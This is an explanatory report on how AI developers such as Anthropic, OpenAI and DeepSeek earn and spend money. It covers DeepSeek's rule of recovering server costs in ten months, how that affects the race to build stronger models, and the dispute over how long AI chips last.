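# Low-price AI companies and the race to build more capable models

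## How an AI service makes money and why developers race

An AI service earns money by running a trained model for customers, who pay per use or by subscription. Most of the companies behind the strongest models sell access to their current model, spend the proceeds and large sums from investors on a stronger one, and count on rapid growth to cover the cost. A few companies operate differently. The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told investors in 2026 that a server should earn back its price in ten months and that this was enough profit. Midjourney, which makes image generators, has no outside investors. Other firms sell access to models trained by others and have no plan to build a leading one.

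Low-price AI companies matter to the debate over how fast AI should advance. A developer that can survive without fast growth may have less reason to hurry, but its low prices may pressure other developers to hurry more.

### One request, from customer to chip

Suppose a programmer's software sends a question to Claude Opus 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The question travels through an API, the connection software uses to send requests to a model. A program in the data centre cuts the text into tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. A group of chips with the model in memory processes the whole question in one pass and then produces the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. The chips work on many customers' answers together, because fetching the model's parameters from memory takes about as long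 for one customer as for dozens. Engineers call this use of a trained model inference, as opposed to training.

An AI service charges by the token. In August 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus 5, according to Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) in *DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A 1,000-token answer therefore brought in 2.5 cents, plus a charge for the question.

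Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, known as an S-1, gives a rough idea of where the 2.5 cents went. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing for the research and development of future models. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its operating loss for the half-year at $693 million. If the programmer's answer carried the company's average costs, inference cost a little under 0.4 cents, computing for future models cost 1.5 cents, and salaries, sales and everything else cost about 0.75 cents. The total is 2.6 cents, so Anthropic lost a tenth of a cent. Individual products may differ from the average, but the company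 as a whole spent four times as much on computing for future models as on running its current ones.

Those numbers include three kinds of cost. The cost of inference (electricity, data-centre space, time on the chips) rises with every request. The chips themselves have to be paid for before any customer has paid. A company that owns its servers spends this money at the start and earns it back later, while Anthropic mostly rents, so it pays for chips through its cloud bill, for both inference and research. The cost of training the next model does not depend on how many people use the current one. A company could stop spending on training and still answer requests, at least until customers left for something better.

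Frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time, cost the most to train. A company can spend less by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on part of the stronger model's ability. This is called distillation. The company can also skip training and run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for others to use.

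### Four measures

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of providing the service, but not research or overheads. A company that takes $10 from customers and spends $4 serving them has a gross margin of 60%.

The payback period is the time a piece of equipment takes to earn back its purchase price. A $300,000 server that brings in $25,000 a month, after electricity and other running costs, has a payback period of 12 months.

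Depreciation, which some companies call hardware amortisation, spreads the cost of equipment over the years its owner expects to use it. Over five years, the same server adds $60,000 to each year's costs.

Utilisation is the share of chips' time or capacity spent on paid work. A server with paid work for 12 hours a day has a utilisation of 50%, so each paid hour has to cover twice as much of the chip cost as it would if the server were always busy.

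A low price lengthens the time a server takes to pay for itself, so a cheap service needs either very efficient software or enough customers to keep its servers busy. The owner's earnings after that depend on how long the server stays useful. The owner does very well if the server runs for another four years at a good price, but may earn little more if customers want something that only newer chips can run cheaply.

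Journalists and investors quote gross margin more often than any other measure, and it needs the most careful reading. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and direct costs of $3.5 billion, mainly inference. Its gross margin was 39%, up from 33% a year earlier, according to Long Yue (龙玥) in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. But *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (Zhang Beibei, 张贝贝, 2026) gives a margin of 42% for the whole of 2025, which makes the improvement look less secure.

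Anthropic's margin has moved much further. Zhang Yaqi put it at 40% for 2025, with a forecast of 63% for 2026. The half-year numbers in the prospectus imply about 85%, and Palazzolo uses the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The margin rose because revenue in that half-year was up 1,300% on the year before, by Kahn's account, while the cost of serving tokens rose 135%.

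Some of the gap between the two companies comes from their different customers. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use. OpenAI got about 60% of its revenue in early 2026 from consumer subscriptions, most commonly at $20 a month, and a flat fee brings in the same amount however much the subscriber uses the model. The companies also count revenue differently. When a cloud partner sells access to its models, Anthropic books the sale as revenue, but Dina (2026) points out in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI books only its share of some such sales. The 39% and 85% figures are therefore only roughly comparable.

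### Paying for research with growth

A company can have a high gross margin and still make a large loss, because gross margin is calculated before research spending is subtracted. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's gross profit was $2.2 billion and its research spending was $8.6 billion. Dina reports that in the third quarter its revenue reached $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, was $10.9 billion. OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of sales, which was still an improvement on the previous quarter. Zhang Beibei reports an internal forecast that the company will break even in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

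In the growth-financed model, a developer spends money it has not yet earned on research and on contracts for computing capacity that will be available years later. It expects much larger sales in the future to cover this spending.

Anthropic follows the same model from a stronger position. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. In that third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rijo quotes the company as attributing the loss to $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long ones, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Excluding the donation charges and staff pay in shares, its operating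 margin was 15%.

The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares and that had risen in value. Headline losses in this industry often include similar charges. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports that OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025 on spending of $34 billion. A company with any revenue can lose more than it spends only if its loss includes such charges.

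So Anthropic comes close to covering its costs from one quarter to the next. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. The risk lies in its purchase commitments, which Nolan reports total about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Rijo adds that they run over about two decades. The total equals 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Spread evenly over 20 years, it would be about $45 billion a year, nearly twice the rate at which the company paid for computing in the first half of 2026.

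Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of how much its customers buy, and those customers have committed to far less. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports, and in June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic told investors in the prospectus. Williams (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Williams argues that the company could struggle to pay if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though 47% in three months is still very fast.

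Developers sign such contracts partly because the alternative is expensive, as the $5 billion of short-term computing showed. A developer that expects to grow can pay high rents now or sign long-term contracts, but it must then grow to pay for those contracts.

Falling prices make the target harder to reach. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, so the company had to sell that much more to keep its revenue level. Growth has come with new models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models six months old or less. Part of that is customers moving to the latest version, so a missed release would not eliminate 80% of sales. But Anthropic would have to pay for its data centres by selling an older model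 while rivals offered newer ones. Its financial commitments require growth, and growth has so far required a steady supply of stronger models, so the company is under financial pressure to develop them quickly.

### The capability race

In a capability race, developers speed up work on stronger models because they fear being behind, and this may reduce safety. In ordinary competition, two companies can try to beat each other on price or customer service for years without either building anything more capable.

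Safety researchers worry about races because safety work takes time. Before releasing a model, a careful developer tests whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, whether it deceives its operators, and whether it works around its restrictions, then fixes what it can and tests again. If this takes eight weeks, the developer loses eight weeks of sales, and if a rival is four weeks behind, it also loses its lead. Each developer may therefore shorten its tests, even if both would prefer that everyone ran them in full. The public bears much of the risk but has no say in the decision. Researchers use formal models of races to work out when this happens and how bad it gets. Racing also leaves governments less time to write rules, and researchers less time to understand one generation of AI models before the next arrives.

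Anthropic's prospectus describes this pressure fairly directly. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI do the work of improving AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Mowshowitz also understands the document to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but that it considers other measures to slow the frontier useful only if the whole industry adopts them. According to Rijo, Anthropic added in the November amendment that it might "imminently" reach its safety policy's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Companies write prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and their lawyers like to list every danger. The passages are good evidence that Anthropic feels the pressure, but they reveal little about how much safety work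 it has given up as a result.

Money is only one reason developers race. Some believe that a less careful company or a hostile country will build the most powerful systems if they do not. Others want to be first for the sake of the science. A developer without debts or investors could still race for either of these reasons, so changing how AI companies finance themselves would remove only some of the pressure.

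### Low prices, small scale and low ambition

A company can have low prices, be small, or not be trying to build the strongest model, and any one of these can be true without the others.

OpenAI, which is neither small nor modest in its aims, cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July 2026, Zhang Beibei reports. DeepSeek is small by sales. It took in about $70 million in the first seven months of 2026, by Zhang Yaqi's figures, while Anthropic took in that much roughly every nine hours in the third quarter. Yet DeepSeek spent many times its revenue on chips and servers over those seven months, which is hard to reconcile with low ambition. A company that runs other developers' open-weight models may have no wish to train a frontier model and still charge as much as customers will pay.

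An AI company may charge a low price for several reasons. Its service may be cheap to run. A company that charges $1 for tokens that cost it 20 cents has a gross margin of 80%, double that of a company that charges $25 for tokens that cost it $15. Or the company may be selling at a loss to win customers and plan to raise prices later. It may also be practicing price restraint, which means deliberately charging less than would bring in the most profit. Outsiders will find restraint difficult to distinguish from the other two, since a company that talks of restraint may also be short of customers, or may have judged that a low price will be more profitable in the long run.

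Because the labels mislead, it is more useful to sort the cases by who pays for the research, whether the company tries to reach the frontier, and how its rivals respond. Customers, a wealthy founder, outside investors, or another developer that gives its models away may pay for the research, but they make different demands, and only some of them need fast growth. A company that tries to reach the frontier adds a competitor to the race, whatever it charges. Its rivals might cut prices and have less to spend on research, or they might put more into research to stay ahead of a product they cannot undercut.

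## DeepSeek's rule of recovering server costs in ten months

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, publishes its models as open weights and sells access to them through an API. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer, and the fund paid for DeepSeek's research until 2026. That spring, Liang sought outside money for the first time. During a nearly four-hour video call, he told potential investors how he sets prices.

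A transcript of the call leaked in July. *Low profile, high AI ambition* (Feng, 2026) dates the meeting to May and notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the document. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (Liu Xiaojie 刘晓洁, 2026) reports that the company also did not respond to the financial news outlet Yicai. The longest version, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, has the gaps and garbled names typical of automatic transcription. Jiemian News (界面新闻), in *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), and other outlets printed extracts with the same pricing passages, but they may all have worked from one file. Liang's reported reaction is better evidence that the transcript is authentic. *The DeepSeek Thesis* (ChinaTalk) reports that he was furious and paused a funding round, which he is unlikely to have done over a forgery. Financial figures published in August also fit his remarks about prices.

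### What Liang told the investors

Liang said he priced all the models on DeepSeek's API so that the company could buy a batch of equipment at the market price and earn back the cost in ten months. He called this "a reasonable profit". The company's books spread the cost of a server over three or five years, he said, but commercially ten months was enough for him.

Liang said he could have charged more. If the price doubled, he said, customers would use about as many tokens, so DeepSeek's revenue would nearly double. When someone on the call commented that a ten-month payback was too much profit, Liang agreed that he had room to cut prices. But he saw little point, because everyone who wanted the service could already afford it and a lower price would hardly increase use.

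Liang also said that DeepSeek had launched one model at a high price because it feared too much demand. The team was unhappy about this, and employees cheered in the company's group chat when he cut the price to a quarter. He did not name the model, but the price cut matches that of V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two main models at the time. Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *中国AI，开始为算力算账* (2026), reports that DeepSeek permanently cut V4-Pro's price by 75% in May, from between 0.1 and 24 yuan per million tokens, depending on the kind of token, to between 0.025 and 6 yuan. The worry about demand also fits V4-Pro. According to China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened*, DeepSeek had told customers to expect a much lower price for the model once Huawei delivered its new Ascend 950 servers in volume later in the year. Although the May cut was described as permanent, DeepSeek raised the price in August.

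The story is hard to reconcile with the claim about doubling, because a company that sets a high price to hold back demand must believe that customers respond to price. Liang may have meant that customers are sensitive to price at the old level but not at a quarter of it. That is possible, but he gave the investors no figures.

Liang's other example of restraint was the consumer business. DeepSeek's chatbot became famous around the Lunar New Year of 2025 and suddenly had a great many users. Liang said he could have spent heavily to compete for them with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but chose not to. He compared these users to sesame seeds, and artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do whatever a person can, to a watermelon that was still to come. DeepSeek kept the app going at low cost because the users might be useful one day, though for now they were purely an expense. He said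 the company at one point did not want to maintain the service at all, but the users would not leave.

### The arithmetic of ten months

Take a server that costs $300,000. To earn that back in ten months, it has to bring in $30,000 a month. If it does so for five years, it brings in $1.8 million, which is 60/10 = 6 times its price. The hardware then uses up a sixth of the revenue, and the gross margin is

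1 − 10/60 = 83.3%.

Liang used the same multiple on the call, equating a ten-month payback with roughly "six times" profit. Strictly, revenue is six times the cost and profit is five times.

The reported accounts come very close to this, with Zhang Yaqi putting the gross margin on DeepSeek's API sales at 82.9% for January to July 2026. Some of the agreement must be luck, because DeepSeek rents servers as well as buying them, it changed its prices during those months, and a three-year server life, which Liang also mentioned, would give a margin of only 72%. But a company with a margin anywhere near 83% is not selling tokens below cost, and the figure makes it more likely that Liang was describing a rule DeepSeek actually used.

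The simple calculation leaves out several costs of very different sizes. Electricity is a small one. If the server draws 10 kilowatts around the clock, it uses 7,300 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs $584 at 8 cents each, or 2% of the server's revenue. Cooling and data-centre space add to that. Interest is also small because the money comes back so quickly. Borrowing $300,000 at 5% a year and repaying it in ten monthly instalments costs about $7,000.

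Idle time matters far more. If the ten-month rule is for a server that is always busy, a server that is busy half the time would take 20 months to recover its cost, and the margin would fall to 67%. Liang did not tell the investors how busy he expected the servers to be.

DeepSeek also provides a lot of service for free. Zhang Yaqi puts the whole company's gross margin at 44.6% on revenue of about 475 million yuan, which implies direct costs of about 263 million yuan. Even if all the revenue came from the API, serving those customers would account for only 81 million yuan of that. At least 182 million yuan (about $27 million), more than twice as much, went on something else, most likely the free chatbot.

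Research and staff add further costs. DeepSeek made a gross profit of about 212 million yuan over the seven months but a net loss of about 715 million, so its other expenses must have exceeded 900 million yuan, more than four times its gross profit.

Liang thought growth would close the gap. He said annual revenue of about $1 billion, roughly eight times the average rate of those seven months, would cover research and everything else. *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, the English version published by Momentum Asia, also quotes him as saying that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would "go all-in on selling APIs", and that this could support a listed company. The margin makes that plausible, since most of the spending goes on future models.

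The ten-month rule also lets a company like DeepSeek charge low prices and still expand without investors. Once a server has recovered its cost, its earnings over the next ten months can buy a second one, provided there are customers for both. Liang thought customers were the limit, and said he would have bought more servers if he had had uses for them.

### The 545% figure from 2025

DeepSeek had published a similar calculation once before. In March 2025 it compared the cost of 24 hours of inference on V3 and R1, its models at the time, with the revenue that usage would have brought in at its list prices. *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*, in The News, reports theoretical revenue of $562,027 a day and a "cost-profit ratio" of up to 545%.

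That ratio is a markup on cost. Revenue was 6.45 times cost, so the day's inference cost about $87,000, and the gross margin was 84.5%. DeepSeek based this result on different revenue and costs from those behind the ten-month rule, although the two results look the same.

DeepSeek calculated a hypothetical revenue by counting every token as if a customer had paid R1's price, although V3 was cheaper, the website and app were free, and API customers got a discount at night. The company warned that its real revenue was much lower. Advisor Perspectives, in *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025), praised the openness but stressed that the profits were only potential. Some readers have missed the warning, including ChinaTalk, which describes the daily $562,027 as money the API earned. At that rate, DeepSeek would have taken in $205 million over a year. Based on the tenfold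 increase that Zhang Yaqi reports, its actual 2025 revenue was about $7 million, or roughly 3% of that amount.

DeepSeek calculated its costs as rent, at $2 an hour for each chip, roughly what a customer would have paid to hire one. Rent covers the owner's electricity, building and profit as well as the chip, and the tenant can stop paying when the work runs out. The payback calculation counts only the purchase price and relies on the server earning money for years after it has paid for itself. In the example above, an eight-chip server at $300,000 costs $37,500 a chip, or 86 cents an hour over five years. The $2 rent is more than twice the hourly cost that an owner would have recorded for the hardware.

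The $37,500 chip has to bring in about $5.10 an hour to recover its cost in ten months. The 2025 calculation implies revenue of $12.90 an hour, enough to recover the cost in four months. DeepSeek could give away more than half of its tokens and still meet the ten-month target, if it sold the rest at list price.

In October 2026 DeepSeek published a much higher figure along with DeepInfer, its software for running models. A chip could generate $38 of revenue an hour at off-peak prices, according to Tencent Tech (腾讯科技) in *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*. DeepSeek did not disclose the cluster's full hardware, its costs or how many of the tokens customers paid for, so the figure is again theoretical. The models, prices and hardware may differ from those of 2025, so the rise from $12.90 to $38 does not measure efficiency alone. Still, chips that process enough text can generate a lot of revenue at very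 low prices per token.

### How DeepSeek makes tokens cheap

DeepSeek reduces the computation each token requires, then serves as many customers as it can on the same chips. One example is its V4.1 Flash model, released in September 2026. The technical details below come from Tencent Tech's account.

A conventional "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. V4.1 Flash is sparse. Most of its parameters belong to many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The model has 552 billion parameters but uses about 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. A dense model of the same size would need about 34 times as much arithmetic to write a token.

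But sparse models are wasteful when a service has few customers. All 552 billion parameters must stay in memory, and a chip has to fetch an expert's parameters whether one token needs them or a hundred do. If each token uses one expert in 32 and 32 tokens are in progress, the average expert handles one token per step, and the chips spend nearly all their time fetching. With 3,200 tokens in progress, the average expert handles a hundred tokens per fetch. The service therefore needs to process many requests together in a very large batch.

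To write answers, DeepSeek spreads the experts across 64 to 128 closely linked chips and combines requests from many customers. It uses separate, ordinary eight-chip servers to read the questions. Reading is mostly arithmetic, while writing is mostly fetching from memory, so the two jobs tend to slow each other down on a shared machine.

Memory limits the size of the batch. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation to avoid recalculating them. This store, called the key-value cache, can fill a chip's memory when texts are long. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced a compressed version that took 5% to 13% of the usual space. V4.1 Flash has shrunk the main part of the cache further, to about 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what the previous generation needed. A conversation of a million tokens now takes up about 0.9 gigabytes, so chips with 40 gigabytes to spare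 can hold 44 such conversations instead of 11.

The cache also saves work when AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, send the same instructions and documents repeatedly. DeepSeek recommends keeping the cache for at least 72 hours so that the model does not have to process them again. Because of this saving, DeepSeek charges its lowest rate for text already in the cache. For V4-Pro after the May cut, that rate was 1/240th of the highest.

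The remaining problem is that chips cost as much at night as during the day. In 2025 DeepSeek moved chips from customer requests to research at night. In July 2026 it introduced separate peak and off-peak prices, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. The two prices give customers a reason to save non-urgent work for quiet hours. A company that trains models has an advantage over one that only serves them, because it always has other work for the chips.

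Liang told the investors that Alibaba and Tencent lacked these optimisations and probably had costs several times higher. He gave no evidence, but an outside test supports a weaker version of the claim. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) describes a company that rented four Nvidia chips for $13,200 a month to run a DeepSeek model itself. It paid twice its previous bill for Anthropic's Claude and could not match DeepSeek's list price. Four chips serving one company cannot build up the batches that a sparse model needs, so the test is a poor guide to what Alibaba could achieve with thousands. DeepSeek has also left the cache system and the software that balances work between groups of chips out of the public version of DeepInfer, partly because they are tied to its own infrastructure.

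Liang's explanation for the gap is harder to accept. He argued that commercial companies have little reason to pursue efficiency because lower costs lead to lower prices and less revenue. But a company that lowers its costs can leave its prices alone and keep the difference. DeepSeek is more unusual for being open about its efficiency methods than for being interested in them. In 2026, OpenAI's engineers found a way to cut inference costs by more than half and kept the method secret, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Giveaway*.

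### A low price with a high margin

DeepSeek is cheap for customers. V4-Pro cost $0.87 per million output tokens before the August increase, by Zhang Yaqi's figures, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, cost $15 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cost $25. In November 2026 DeepSeek's app began showing users what each exchange would cost at API prices. TMTPost (钛媒体), in *DeepSeek给智能装上了电表*, gives the price of saying "hello" as 0.000528 yuan.

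Prices per token can mislead, since one model may need several times as many tokens as another to finish the same job, or may fail at it. Zhou (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calls the token a poor proxy for value for this reason among others. But the 29-fold price difference between V4-Pro and Opus 5 is large enough that V4-Pro would probably still cost less after adjusting for token use, at least on tasks that both can do.

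DeepSeek's margin is wide despite its low price. If V4-Pro earned the API's average margin, its $0.87 price included about 15 cents of direct costs, and DeepSeek could have charged 30 cents and still taken in twice those costs. Zhang Yaqi compares the API's margin with a forecast of 63% for Anthropic in 2026, though the half-year figures that Kahn reports from Anthropic's prospectus imply about 85%. DeepSeek's API customers pay roughly six times what it costs to serve them, while Anthropic's pay about three times at the 63% margin or seven times at 85%. At either margin, DeepSeek's tokens are cheaper mainly because its costs are lower, and its model is also less capable.

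So "affordable" describes the price customers pay, while "reasonable" is Liang's judgement of DeepSeek's margin. People would not usually call a shop's 83% gross margin modest. AI companies have a better case for a margin that high, because they pay for research out of it and can sell each generation of models for only a short time. Liang added that DeepSeek took risks and had to invest in advance. But these are reasons for charging well above cost, and Anthropic could give them too.

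A company practises price restraint in the full sense when it turns down much higher profits that it could earn by charging more. By Liang's account, DeepSeek could have earned much more. If it doubled its price and use fell by 5%, its revenue would rise by 90% while it served slightly fewer tokens, so its gross profit would more than double.

Elsewhere in the call, Liang gave a more commercial reason for the same price. He said that when DeepSeek sets prices to recover its server costs in ten months, other companies that run its open models cannot make a profit, because their costs are too high. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, they could offer the same model at twenty times those costs and take its customers.

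The price is therefore close to the level at which competitors would start to appear. Economists call this limit pricing, in which a seller gives up some profit today to keep others out of the market. The threat of competition also casts doubt on the claim that revenue would nearly double. A host that only breaks even at DeepSeek's current price would have a 50% margin if it matched DeepSeek at twice that price. Customers might stay for the first few weeks, but they could then buy the same model from someone else. Liang partly admitted this when he told the investors that a higher price might bring in more money in the short term, but that in the long term it was hard to say.

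### Why take less

Liang's main argument for restraint was that companies lose to competitors that want less. If a developer aims to take 5% of the world's economic output, another will beat it by offering the same service for 1%, and a third will beat the second by settling for 0.1%. The undercutting stops only when a company takes too little to survive. He named OpenAI as a company that wanted too much. He thought that planning to take a large share was dangerous even before any money had come in, because it created opponents.

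He thought the prize was so big that a small part of it would be plenty. A company therefore needed a way to limit its own gains, and DeepSeek's was to publish its models. This is the most persuasive part of his case, because a promise to keep prices low is worth little when the company can change its mind. Once a model's parameters are public, anyone with enough chips can undercut the company's prices. DeepSeek cannot take back a model it has released, though it could keep the next one closed.

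In standard economics, when several sellers offer much the same thing at much the same cost, each gains by undercutting the others, and profits shrink. This suggests that DeepSeek's six-fold multiple will not last, since a rival with equally low costs could charge half as much and still have a gross margin of about two-thirds. Liang expected something like this, and told the investors that the multiple might fall to four or three, though no further. Over a five-year server life, a multiple of four means a payback period of 15 months and a margin of 75%, while a multiple of three means 20 months and 67%. A competitor willing to accept those terms today would be taking a smaller margin than DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's protection comes from its lower costs, and restraint in pricing would not be enough by itself.

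Liang also had internal reasons for keeping prices low. He described keeping the team together as DeepSeek's only core interest, and employees liked working on something that people could afford. Efficient inference also helps research, because a company with few chips can run larger models if each token takes less computation. These motives are probably real, but Liang did not rely on them alone to keep staff. He told the investors that the new funding had greatly reduced the risk of people leaving, since staff now held valuable share options.

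A sceptic can explain almost all of this as ordinary competitive strategy. Wu's annotated translation, *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026), argues that giving models away weakens every developer's pricing power and encourages programmers to build around DeepSeek's models. Wu also points out that Liang cannot prove his claim to have lost nothing through generosity, since nobody can observe what a closed DeepSeek would have earned. DeepSeek is also not alone in charging low prices. Zhou reports that Chinese developers cut API prices by as much as 99% over the six months to November 2026. Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) interpreted the August increase as a sign that such companies also have to make money.

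Even DeepSeek's refusal to chase consumers was less of a sacrifice than it appears. In early 2025 DeepSeek had few chips and no outside investors, while ByteDance had plenty of money and a huge audience. Liang acknowledged that he did not have much to spend in the year he was describing. DeepSeek would probably have lost a competition for consumers, so staying out was sensible but took little self-denial.

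The sceptical reading explains DeepSeek's prices better, because a company using limit pricing would charge roughly the same even without goodwill. It explains the published methods less well, because they helped competitors lower their costs, and Liang said he would gladly help them further. He called restraint a strategy and never claimed that it was the opposite of self-interest. He was also asking investors for money, so he had good reason to present a low price as both generous and profitable.

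On either reading, DeepSeek shows restraint only in its pricing. Liang told the investors that he would buy as many chips as he could get on reasonable terms, and that ideally he would spend the entire funding round on them within six months.

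## How long AI chips last, and what that does to a low price

DeepSeek's ten-month rule gives a gross margin of 83% only if a server keeps earning for five years. At the same prices, a server that lasts two years gives a much lower margin. Nobody yet knows how long the chips bought in the AI boom will stay useful. This became a public dispute in November 2025, when the investor Michael Burry accused the largest technology companies of choosing chip lifespans that made their profits look higher.

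### Burry's claim and the replies

Burry, who became famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, objected to how these companies depreciate their servers. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) uses the example of a company that buys $1 billion of servers. If it expects to use them for six years, it records an expense of about $167 million a year, compared with about $333 million if it expects to use them for three. The company pays the same cash either way, but with the six-year estimate its reported profit is about $167 million higher in each of the first three years.

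Burry thought the companies were greatly overstating how long their hardware would last. According to the National Law Review, he compared the four to six years in their accounts with a hardware replacement cycle of two to three years, and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". His estimate averages about $59 billion a year. By comparison, Wallstreetcn reported in June 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together recorded about $116 billion of depreciation a year.

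The American Bazaar reports on a memo that Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, sent to Wall Street analysts. Nvidia said that customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they use them for that long, and that A100 chips, released in 2020, still run at high utilisation. Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) reports that Burry stands by his criticism. Nvidia sells more chips if buyers believe they last, so its opinion should carry less weight, but anyone can check whether customers still pay for A100s.

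The companies that own the chips also argued that they last a long time. CoreWeave, which rents Nvidia chips to AI developers, signs leases of four years or more and told Bloomberg it could rent the chips out again afterwards, according to Valens Research. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. A year earlier, the research firm Alpine Macro had estimated that software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, according to Fortune (2025). Alpine Macro added that inference often does not need the newest hardware, because an operator can use a larger number of older chips instead.

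The accounting analyst Steve Cooper rejects the charge of fraud on different grounds. In *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026), he points out that under accounting rules a useful life is the period for which a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can correctly assign different lives to the same chip. Accounting for resale value also narrows the gap in their yearly depreciation. If one company keeps a $37,500 chip for six years until it is worthless, it records $6,250 a year. If another sells the same chip after three years for $12,500, it records $8,333 a year, a third more, even though it keeps the chip for half as long.

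Cooper also argues that companies that overestimate how long their equipment will last eventually have to record a loss, when they retire it early. Amazon took charges of about $920 million for early retirements. This is a fair answer to an accusation of fraud, but it would not reassure an investor who bought shares because of the earlier profits.

### The lives in the accounts

Most of these companies lengthened their server lives before the dispute began. DSHR's Blog (2025) lists the changes: Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, Alphabet did the same in 2023, Amazon and Oracle went from five to six in 2024, and Meta went from five to five and a half in January 2025. The latest annual reports give these lives, for servers in general and not for AI chips alone:

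| Company | Server life | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some equipment | From six years to five for that equipment, January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most equipment to 5.5 years, January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | From four years to six, 2023 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | From four years to six, July 2022 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | From five years to six, January 2023 |

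On the same day, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for its servers and Meta lengthened its own. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* quotes Amazon attributing its change to the "increased pace of technology development", especially in AI. The shorter life added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025 and cut its net income by $1 billion. Meta's longer life cut its depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its net income. Cooper's explanation may account for the difference, since Amazon rents servers to outside customers, who can ask for something newer, while Meta uses its chips for its own products, but an outsider can't tell from the accounts whether it does.

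In July 2026, Microsoft began spreading the cost of its data centre and office buildings over 25 years instead of 15, CFO Dive reports, but it did not change the period for its servers. Its finance chief expected the change to bring only a minimal benefit to operating income.

Microsoft's past experience also can't show that its current equipment will last six years, because hardly any of it is that old. According to the company's annual report, the original cost of its servers, network equipment and software rose from $132.8 billion in June 2025 to $215.9 billion a year later. At least 38% of that equipment, by cost, was therefore less than a year old.

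### Accounting life, physical life and economic life

Much of the argument comes from people using "life" in different senses. The accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase price. The physical life ends when the chip breaks down and is not worth repairing. The economic life ends when the chip earns less than it costs to run.

AI chips seem to work for many years. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* reports that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, retired its Nvidia K80, P100 and P40 chips in 2023, seven to nine years after their launch. The V100 lasted about seven and a half years. Those chips drew less power than today's, and Azure had far fewer of them, so they are only a rough guide to how long current chips will last. Still, Ornn Compute is probably right that old chips lose value because better ones appear, and seldom because they fail.

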